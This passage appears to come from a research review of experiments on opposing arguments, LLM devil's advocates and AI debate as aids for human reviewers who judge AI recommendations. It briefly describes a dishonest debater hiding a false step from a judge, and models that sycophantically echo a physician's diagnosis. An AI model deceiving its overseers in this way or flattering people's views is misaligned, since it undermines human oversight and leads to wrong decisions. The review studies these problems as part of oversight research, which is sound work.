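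Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had not simply become more contrary, since rejecting right and wrong verdicts alike would have lowered accuracy. It would have, but only slightly. With 12 right verdicts and eight wrong ones, people who rejected both kinds 20 percentage points more often would lose only four percentage points of accuracy. An experiment with about 45 people per group could miss a drop of that size.

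*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more recent test that used language models throughout. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

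Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only R1's answer. A second group also saw an argument that the answer was correct, a third saw arguments for and against it, a fourth saw R1's full reasoning trace (the text it produced before answering), and a fifth saw a summary of that trace. The published accuracy figures imply how often each group accepted wrong answers.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Accuracy |
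|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12 points | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 60% |

When people read arguments both for and against the model's answer, they accepted wrong answers 11 to 12 percentage points less often, and right answers about seven points less often, than when they read only the argument for it. The 2023 fact-checking study found the same pattern, but here the models were newer and people could see the recommendation. This strengthens the case that the opposing argument itself makes people warier.

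Palod and colleagues conclude that showing both sides was the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who read the full reasoning trace were just as accurate as those who read both sides. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but the gap between the two acceptance rates was the same. Each group also made only about 200 judgements, so the two-point difference in accuracy between the one-sided and two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance.

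The researchers deliberately chose a task in which participants could not check the answer, so any benefit from the two-sided arguments must have come from comparing the texts. The arguments helped most when participants doubted that they could solve the problem themselves. When a problem was familiar, the reasoning trace or its summary seemed to help more.

### When the reviewer can ask questions or do research

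In practice, many reviewers can also look into the answer themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which participants could do this. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer and the probability that it was right. Half of them then read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. After that, everyone could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked before giving a final answer. They knew that GPT-3.5 was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

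Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answers. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, the people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on the questions it had got right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the people who had read both arguments were about 16 points more accurate on those questions than the others.

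This is the most encouraging result so far, because people seem to have caught more errors with no downside. Two other findings make that doubtful. People who had read both arguments roughly tripled the odds they gave the model's answer, while the others multiplied them by about five. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would make people more selective, moving them further towards right answers than wrong ones, but found no significant effect of that kind.

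People who had read both arguments ended with probabilities that matched the outcomes less well (p = .006), though their accuracy did not drop. The scoring can explain this, because an answer counted as correct if the participant gave it a probability above 50%. Someone who starts at even odds and triples them in favor of the model's answer ends at 75%, and someone who multiplies them by five ends at about 83%. If the model is right, both are scored as correct. The opposing case may therefore have made people less sure of right answers without changing their minds. A reviewer who required a high probability before approving a decision might still have rejected some of those answers.

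The conversations also show how people caught the model's errors. Participants got the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together by approaching the question from several directions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods may stop working as models improve, because a model that is consistent in its errors leaves no contradictions to find.

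The researchers' second experiment tested whether reviewers will find errors when told what to check, which is the hope behind showing them an opposing case, though this experiment didn't include one. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same subjects. All of the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, along with its supporting argument. They then had about 20 minutes per question to research it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. For one translation into Lojban, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two candidate words for "cry".

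The list did not help. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since finding support for any one of GPT-4's claims may have made participants more confident in its conclusion. The list was also part of the problem, since subject experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

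This weakens the hopeful prediction in two ways. Reviewers who have seen the recommendation may check the facts and become more convinced of a wrong answer. And an opposing case helps them find an error only if it mentions the right fact. In the heating claim, the boiler invoice would decide the question, but an opposing case might focus on the applicant's age or the cold weather, and a reviewer who checked those would learn nothing relevant to the decision.

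### Naming an alternative in order to reject it

A contrastive rationale also shows the reviewer a second option, but argues that it is worse. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to make people think more carefully.

The researchers asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. According to the explanation, written by GPT-4, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates was better for flexibility. The researchers chose the alternative using a simple model, trained on other people's answers, that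 predicted which exercise people were likely to have in mind. The AI suggested the best exercise for ten of the 14 characters.

Participants followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided or contrastive. Overall accuracy was 58% with one-sided explanations and 56% with contrastive ones, which is not a significant difference. Both were much better than the 31% that people achieved without AI. But when the suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, half as often as people working alone.

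In another condition, participants chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion and an explanation contrasting it with their choice. They followed wrong suggestions 59% of the time. This was unexpected, because earlier studies had found that people who commit to an answer first are less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that choosing first didn't protect participants here because the explanation persuaded them that their own choice was worse.

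Participants learned more from contrastive explanations than from one-sided ones. When they later chose exercises without any AI, those who had read contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had read one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had worked without AI throughout. An organisation might reasonably use contrastive explanations to train staff, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that they would make staff better at catching errors.

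The comparison with an opposing case is limited because whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative was also wrong, and usually worse, so weighing the two could never lead to the right answer. In a yes-or-no decision, the alternative to a wrong recommendation is always right. But with seven exercises, or a long list of possible diagnoses, a system has to choose which alternative to argue for, and even a well-argued opposing case will mislead if it supports another wrong answer.

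### How often must the model be wrong?

A short calculation shows when an opposing case improves decisions overall. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose that showing the opposing case raises accuracy on the wrong recommendations by *G* and lowers it on the right ones by *L*. Total accuracy then changes by

*eG* − (1 − *e*)*L*.

The change is positive only if

*e* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

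If the opposing case makes reviewers more sceptical of every recommendation by the same amount, *G* equals *L* and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls as the added scepticism becomes more concentrated on wrong recommendations.

In the fact-checking study, *G* was 0.21 and *L* was 0.14, so the threshold is 0.14 / 0.35, or 40%. GPT-3.5 was wrong about only 22% of the claims. For every 1,000 claims, readers of both sides would correctly judge about 46 more of the 220 that GPT-3.5 got wrong but about 109 fewer of the 780 it got right, a net loss of 63 correct decisions.

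The figures from Palod and colleagues give a threshold of about 39%. Half the answers in their experiment were wrong, which is above that threshold, so showing both sides did slightly better. In the hotel-review experiment, 40% of the verdicts were wrong, which is very close to the threshold, and accuracy didn't change detectably.

This agreement is partly luck. Given the spread of scores in the fact-checking study, *L* could plausibly be from about 4 to 24 percentage points and *G* from about 5 to 37, so the true threshold could be far from 40%. In the experiment with the law, medicine and Lojban questions, *L* was too small to detect. If it was really zero, the opposing case would improve accuracy at any error rate. The studies do support the conclusion that *G* tends to be larger than *L*, but not by enough to make up for how much more often models are right than wrong.

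So far, the calculation has treated all mistakes as equally bad. Often they aren't. If an agency wrongly refuses a heating claim and the reviewer confirms the refusal, someone may go without heating. If the reviewer overturns a correct refusal, the agency pays out money it didn't owe. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation costs five times as much as rejecting a right one. The opposing case is then worth showing if

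*e* > *L* / (5*G* + *L*),

which is about 12% with the fact-checking figures. GPT-3.5's error rate of 22% is well above that. The 46 wrong acceptances avoided would be worth 231 wrong rejections, at a cost of 109, so the same display that lowered accuracy would now be a clear improvement.

If *G* and *L* stay the same, however, the argument for showing both sides weakens as models improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations that reviewers could wrongly reject. The table uses the fact-checking figures to show how much worse a wrong acceptance must be than a wrong rejection for the benefit of showing the opposing case to equal the harm.

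| Share of recommendations that are wrong | How many times worse a wrong acceptance must be |
|---|---|
| 22% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 1% | 66 |

A ratio of 13 or even 66 may be realistic for some decisions, such as reading a scan, where a mistake can mean a missed cancer, but it probably isn't for routine ones.

*G* and *L* will probably change, though, and it is hard to predict how. A better model can write a more convincing case against a correct recommendation, which would increase *L*. Its remaining errors may be on harder questions, where reviewers are less able to recognise a sound objection, which would reduce *G*. But it may also be more likely to name the fact that shows its recommendation is wrong, at least when the file contains that fact.

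Other ways of making people warier face the same trade-off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on LSAT questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. They tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and replacing direct answers with hints. These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions.

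An organisation can choose to show the opposing case only for some recommendations. The formula uses the error rate among those recommendations, which can be much higher than the model's overall error rate. Suppose a model handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Based on the fact-checking figures, showing both sides on every claim would correct about 10 errors and introduce 133. If the organisation could pick out 60 doubtful claims, perhaps because a second model disagreed with the first, and 30 of them were wrong, showing both sides only on those 60 would correct about six errors and introduce about four.

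That turns a large loss into a small gain, but it leaves 44 of the 50 errors in place, including all 20 in the claims that nobody flagged. It also requires a way to tell which recommendations are doubtful. For future work, Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing an explanation when it is probably right and the original passages when it is probably wrong. They add that this might need better estimates of a model's uncertainty.

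## What happens when the model acts as devil's advocate to a person or a group?

A designer can tell a devil's advocate to oppose the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's first judgement, or a group's majority view. The choice matters because the three can lead to opposite objections on the same case.

### Three targets

In the heating claim, the AI recommends refusal, but the boiler invoice shows that the claim should be granted. If one reviewer goes along with the refusal, a devil's advocate will bring up the invoice whether it opposes the AI or the reviewer, because the two agree.

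Now suppose another reviewer notices the invoice unaided and wants to grant the claim. An advocate that opposes the AI's recommendation supports her, but one that opposes her judgement gives her a second text in favour of refusing, just after she has caught the AI's mistake.

The table covers every combination for a yes-or-no decision.

| AI's recommendation | Reviewer's first judgement | Advocate against the AI argues for | Advocate against the reviewer argues for |
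|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The wrong answer | The wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | The wrong answer | The right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | The right answer | The right answer |
| Wrong | Right | The right answer | The wrong answer |

An advocate against a group's majority follows the last column, with the majority in place of the reviewer.

Of the three designs, only an advocate against the recommendation is a check on the AI, because it opposes every wrong recommendation. The other two are checks on people, so they argue against the AI's recommendation when people agree with it and for it when people disagree.

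Arguing against people can still be worthwhile. In a yes-or-no decision, an advocate argues for the right answer as often as its target is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time and unaided reviewers are right 70%, an advocate against the AI argues for the right answer in 10% of cases, and an advocate against the reviewer does so in 30%. The advocate against the reviewer might improve decisions more, but partly by persuading reviewers to agree with the AI, which doesn't help if their job is to catch the AI's errors.

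### Devil's advocates in group discussions

Group members can hold back objections to avoid conflict or follow the crowd, so a group may not catch an AI's errors better than an individual would. Chiang, Lu and colleagues had earlier found that groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024), they tested whether an LLM acting as devil's advocate could help.

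The researchers recruited 350 people online, who formed 120 groups of three (some groups later lost a member). Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants read a profile with details such as age, race and criminal record, and made their own prediction. They then saw a prediction from a model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat window and made a final prediction. The majority's final prediction became the group's.

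RiskComp was a conventional classifier, not a language model. The researchers had removed Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data so that it would do badly on them. In the pool of cases they used, RiskComp's predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate, opposing either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first prediction. A non-interactive version posted three short questions or criticisms at the start and then stayed out of the discussion. One of them was "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", which was exactly the right question. An interactive version responded to the chat in three steps:

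1. GPT-3.5 classified each new message as analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither.
2. If the message was analysis, GPT-3.5 classified whether it agreed with the position under attack.
3. If it did, GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence or two challenging the reasoning.

The researchers compared each version with 24 groups that had no devil's advocate.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Difference from groups without one |
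|---|---|---|
| Interactive, against the AI | 28 | More accurate (p = .047) |
| Non-interactive, against the AI | 28 | Possibly followed right recommendations more often (p = .062) |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None detected |
| Non-interactive, against the majority | 23 | None detected |

The gain in accuracy was small. Chiang and colleagues scored each group relative to the other groups that judged the same defendant, and the interactive devil's advocate that argued against the AI raised this score by 0.135 standard deviations. When decisions are scored 0 for wrong and 1 for right, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the gain was probably no more than seven percentage points, or about one extra correct decision in every 15.

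The evidence is also weak. The researchers compared four advocates with the control on three measures. Even if none of the advocates had any effect, each of those 12 comparisons would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing a p-value below .05. None of the advocates significantly reduced agreement with wrong recommendations, so it isn't clear that the more accurate groups caught more of RiskComp's errors.

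Most of the gain came from the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was usually wrong about Black defendants with few earlier offences, and for them the interactive advocates seemed to reduce agreement with its errors, but not reliably. Chiang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was given RiskComp's predictions but not details of its training data. With that information, it might have been able to tell groups which predictions to distrust.

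The experiment was also unusually favourable to an objector. RiskComp was wrong about 44% of the time on average across the pool of cases, which is above the break-even point of roughly 40% implied by the fact-checking figures. Participants could not have known this, because RiskComp had been right in 75% of their practice cases. With a more accurate AI, an advocate that objected every time would have argued for the wrong answer far more often.

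Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocates against the majority may have failed because GPT-3.5's arguments weren't creative or persuasive enough, or because the challenge lowered people's confidence. Groups talked less when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged the AI. A simpler explanation is that an advocate against the majority argued for RiskComp's answer whenever most of the group disagreed with it, so it would have pushed some groups away from the AI and others towards it.

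### How groups reacted to the objections

Groups whose interactive advocate argued against the AI wrote about 200 more words of discussion than groups without an advocate. Their members did not report significantly more mental demand, effort or frustration than other participants. They rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition did, although their decisions were the most accurate. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than people in groups without an advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. An organisation that judged such a tool by a satisfaction survey might therefore drop an effective one.

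The chat logs contain both useful and useless objections. GPT-3.5 asked people to state their assumptions, invited quiet members to speak, and corrected someone who had taken a 21-year-old defendant for a juvenile. But it also repeated itself until one group decided to ignore it, and it kept asking about facts that weren't in the profile. When another group predicted that a man with 19 earlier crimes would reoffend, GPT-3.5 urged them to consider that his current charge was only a misdemeanour, and one member replied that there was "no time to rethink".

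A newer model would probably repeat itself less. But if a model objects every time, people may still learn to ignore it before it raises an objection that matters. The researchers didn't record why some participants dropped out, so the results may leave out the people the advocate annoyed most.

### Objecting to the reviewer's own judgement

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI devil's advocate that argued against a person's own judgement. The study asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, received help from an AI, and then made a final choice. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 80% of the time. The AI was right on 90% of the items in half the conditions and 65% in the other half, and participants knew which AI they had.

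The AI played one of three roles. As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely but made no recommendation. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's choice and suggested another category, even if the AI agreed with the participant. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, so the devil's advocate argued against a correct choice on about 16 of the 20 items.

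| | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Higher with the recommender than with either other role | Higher with the analyser than with the devil's advocate |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Lower with the devil's advocate or analyser than with the recommender |
| Underreliance | Lower with the recommender than with either other role | Higher with the devil's advocate |

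The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and it didn't give the best accuracy with either AI. Participants were also reluctant to keep using it, however accurate the AI was.

These results are tentative. Each condition had only about 23 people. The more accurate AI was wrong on just two of the 20 items, so its overreliance figures depend on those two. Neither the devil's advocate nor the analyser showed the AI's recommendation. As in the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, people may have followed fewer wrong recommendations because they never saw them. The objections were only highlighted words, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to a written argument.

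A devil's advocate like this one argues against the person's answer without being given the person's reasons. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that criticises the reasons instead. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. They also chose which of eight features, such as living area or kitchen quality, supported their prediction, and rated their confidence.

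A price-prediction model then tested the argument. If *y* is the participant's prediction, *x* is the set of features they cited and *j* is a feature they left out, the model calculated

Δ = P(*y* | *x* and *j*) − P(*y* | *x*).

The system measured how much the omitted feature changed the probability of the participant's prediction. If the change reached the researchers' threshold of 0.04, the system asked the participant how adding the feature would change their own confidence. It then showed how the model's confidence changed and what the sales data suggested. The system also looked for cited features that weakened the prediction, and for a different price category that some of the features might support. Because participants had to answer each question themselves first, this method is closer than a ready-made counterargument to the 1984 consider-the-opposite exercise.

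The system never revealed the model's prediction, and its messages were fixed templates with the numbers filled in, not text from a language model. The study had 402 participants, including some who worked alone and others who received evidence for and against each price category. The table compares the two most relevant groups on ten houses, for which the model's predictions were 80% accurate.

| | Recommendation with explanation | Criticism of the participant's reasoning |
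|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model when it was right | 80% | 72% |
| Final answer matched the model when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Gap | 13 points | 18 points |

The criticism reduced overreliance (p = .035) and increased underreliance (p = .019). The gap widened by about five points, so participants may have become slightly better at telling right from wrong predictions, but the researchers did not test this difference.

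The same break-even calculation applies to these figures. The loss on right recommendations, *L*, was eight percentage points. The gain on wrong ones, *G*, was at most 13, since a participant who avoided the model's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The model would therefore have to be wrong at least 38% of the time for criticism to produce better decisions than recommendations. It was wrong 20% of the time, which implies that criticism lowered accuracy by about four points relative to recommendations. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people who received recommendations and people who received criticism, but only those who received recommendations were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone.

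Participants who received criticism also reported more mental demand and effort than those who received recommendations, and 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer said they would rather have had a direct recommendation. Some complained of too much information or said the system made them doubt themselves. Overreliance fell significantly only among people who knew more about housing markets, had a degree or were very familiar with AI. These subgroup results are exploratory and rely on self-reports, but people plausibly need some knowledge of a subject to make use of criticism.

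Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Recommender*, propose a similar role for AI in management, a "Challenger-AI" that questions assumptions and points out weaknesses. They predict that managers will consider information more thoroughly and make better decisions, but have a higher mental workload. They describe a comparison with an AI recommender but report no results.

### Physicians and second opinions

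Professionals might make better use of an objection than online participants do, since they can judge whether it is sound. Several relevant trials have included physicians, but they mostly tested an AI that gave its own opinion and, unlike a devil's advocate, could agree with the physician.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which an AI gave either the first or the second opinion on a diagnosis. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

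When the AI gave its opinion after the clinician, its answers often matched the clinician's, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a sample of 58 cases that the researchers examined afterwards. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, compared with 3% when it went first. Its recommendations for what to do next overlapped completely with the clinician's in 52% of cases when it went second and 24% when it went first.

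The trial therefore can't show how setting out disagreements affects diagnosis. It compared whole ways of working, so any benefit could have come from the AI's knowledge rather than its objections. In about half of the sampled second opinions, the AI added no competing diagnosis. GPT-4o behaved similarly with the radiology reports described earlier, sometimes agreeing with whichever finding it believed a doctor had made. A model that has seen the physician's answer may agree too readily, but one told to act as devil's advocate can't agree even when the physician is right.

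*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives an idea of how physicians respond when nothing argues against the AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

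The researchers also ran the assistant in the background when doctors couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where it was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden (p = .09). Because doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion, counting every match as overreliance would have exaggerated it. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate, though it could still be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the AI because doctors without it couldn't consult any reference works. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

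Other trials support the concern that physicians defer to wrong advice. Bokov and colleagues cite one in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. They also cite a study in which model-written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors. None of these trials included an objection from an assigned devil's advocate, so they don't show whether physicians would use one better than the participants in Chiang and colleagues' experiment did.

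### Assigned and sincere dissent

Management researchers and psychologists studied devil's advocates long before language models existed. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found benefits from devil's advocacy. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that role-played dissent was weaker than dissent from people who meant it. An assigned objector may therefore be better than none but worse than a sincere one.

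Chiang and colleagues describe why playing devil's advocate may weaken dissent. People may argue less convincingly for a position they don't believe in, and they may hold back because they worry about being accepted by the rest of the group.

There is another reason, which applies however well the person argues. Sincere disagreement is itself evidence, because someone has looked at the same case and reached a different conclusion. Its strength depends on how much more often the objector disagrees with wrong recommendations than with right ones:

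odds of an error after an objection = odds before × P(objection | wrong) / P(objection | right).

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A sincere colleague objects to 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. When she objects, the chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 10% to 60 in 150, or 40%. A devil's advocate objects to all 1,000, so the chance stays at 10%. The reviewer learns nothing from the mere fact of its objection and has to judge the content of the objection.

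Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could avoid the weaknesses of human role-play by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints" without threatening anyone's place in the group. With a model, no member has to be the one who disagrees, and the model may argue more fluently than a half-hearted colleague. But GPT-3.5 opposed RiskComp because it was prompted to, so its objections were as role-played as a person's would have been. Chiang and colleagues later use the weakness of role-played dissent to explain why the devil's advocates that argued against the majority had so little effect.

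A designer can get closer to sincere dissent by showing an objection only when a second, independent model disagrees with the first, as in the hotel-review experiment. The second model's disagreement can be informative even if the model doesn't hold beliefs the way a person does.

This has a drawback, because reviewers will also draw conclusions when the second model doesn't object. If it performed like the colleague, it would raise no objection to 850 recommendations, of which 40 would be wrong. Reviewers would be right to trust those 850 more, since under 5% are wrong, but they would also be less likely to check the 40 errors. The proportion of errors among recommendations without an objection would be higher if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

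It is also uncertain whether people treat a model's dissent as they treat a person's. Chiang and colleagues told participants that the objector was a devil's advocate and displayed it as a red skull, but participants still answered its questions, praised it and lost their tempers with it. A direct test would give two groups the same objections, telling one group that the model had been instructed to object and the other that it had reached a different conclusion independently. If nothing else differed, any difference in how often reviewers changed their decisions would come from how sincere they thought the objections were.

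## Can people find the right answer when two models argue opposite sides?

In a debate, the judge doesn't have to wonder whether an objection is sincere, because the two models argue for opposite answers and one of them must be wrong. In two recent studies, people's accuracy rose by about seven and 16 percentage points after they judged such debates. But both studies compared debate with an adviser much less reliable than the models organisations use for recommendations.

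### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on work that people can't assess directly. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
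5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

In the original game, the models choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but experimenters usually assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one to see whether the model with the right answer wins.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate a possible debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference may change with every statement, so the debate should continue until neither model can change it again.

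The paper uses complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and check, to explain why an opponent helps. Let *H* be the judge, who answers yes or no after reading a question *q* and an argument *x*. A lone adviser can get a yes whenever

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

which means that at least one argument would convince the judge. If an opponent can reply with *y*, a yes requires

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

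which means that some argument would still convince the judge after every possible reply. Further turns add further conditions of this kind.

Extra turns can also reduce a large dispute to one that the judge can settle. Suppose a model overstates how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. Its opponent can make it give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and makes the model split it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

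This reasoning assumes perfect debaters and a judge who gets each small step right. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for people. They worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another obstacle, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater makes a case with a false step. The opponent can only guess where that step is, and so can't point the judge to it.

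### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

Researchers need a baseline for debate, because any text about a question might help a judge answer it. They usually choose consultancy, in which a single model argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This comparison is fair in one respect, because a debate also gives both answers equal space.

A consultant that argues for the right answer only half the time is a far worse guide than an ordinary recommendation. A reviewer who always agreed with the consultant would be right 50% of the time, compared with 90% for one who always agreed with a model that gets 90% of claims right. Debate can therefore do better than consultancy and still do worse than a plain recommendation.

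### Short debates and hidden texts

Early experiments with people found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for a right or wrong answer to a question about each story, quoted passages in support, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with each story, which they saw alone, with the quoted passages, or with both the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

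*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea that opposing arguments might need to answer each other to be helpful. The 16 judges had done well in a pilot and had up to five minutes per judgement. They chose the right answer 75% of the time with only the story and quotations, 73% with opposing arguments added, and 72% with rebuttals as well. The differences were not significant, and there was no sign that the arguments or rebuttals helped.

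Results improved when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters quoted from a hidden text and the judge could question them. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which only one side argues, when the debaters were skilled people, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that it was ineffective when GPT-4 argued instead. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models did help. Their human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

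Hiding the text matters because it makes the judge depend on the debaters for facts, and a second debater supplies facts that the first would leave out. The reviewer of the heating claim already has the bank statement, the boiler invoice and the engineer's report, so debaters could direct her to the invoice but couldn't reveal anything she couldn't read for herself. A busy reviewer is more like the judges who had the story but little time to read it, and only the quotations helped those judges.

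Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, but in 2018 most systems were less capable than people. They suggested imitating that gap by giving the debaters information hidden from the judge. Two more recent studies come closer to a reviewer's situation, because the judges weren't answering questions about a text that only the debaters could read.

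### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They screened 650 candidates and selected 68, half with mainstream views on the subject and half sceptical of those views. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less effectively than surgical masks.

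Participants judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence. They then spent three rounds with two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant and judged the claim again. Participants could question the models in both conditions, and the models could cite reference sources. Most participants judged several claims, which produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Difference afterwards |
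|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 5 points |

Debate led to significantly higher accuracy than consultancy overall and among people with mainstream views (p < .01 for both), but not among sceptics (p = .2). About half of the 15-point difference among people with mainstream views arose because consultancy made them less accurate, although the paper's summary presents the difference as an improvement. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the evidence that its advantage over consultancy depended on people's views is weak (p = .13).

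People's confidence made more difference than which side they favored. Participants who began with a wrong answer and less than 40% confidence switched to the right one after 62% of debates. Those who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence switched after only 33%. This fits the worry that judges will believe what they already want to believe, although even the most confident participants sometimes changed their minds.

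### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The same group ran the debates on moral dilemmas described earlier, but in this study each question had a right answer and people acted as judges.

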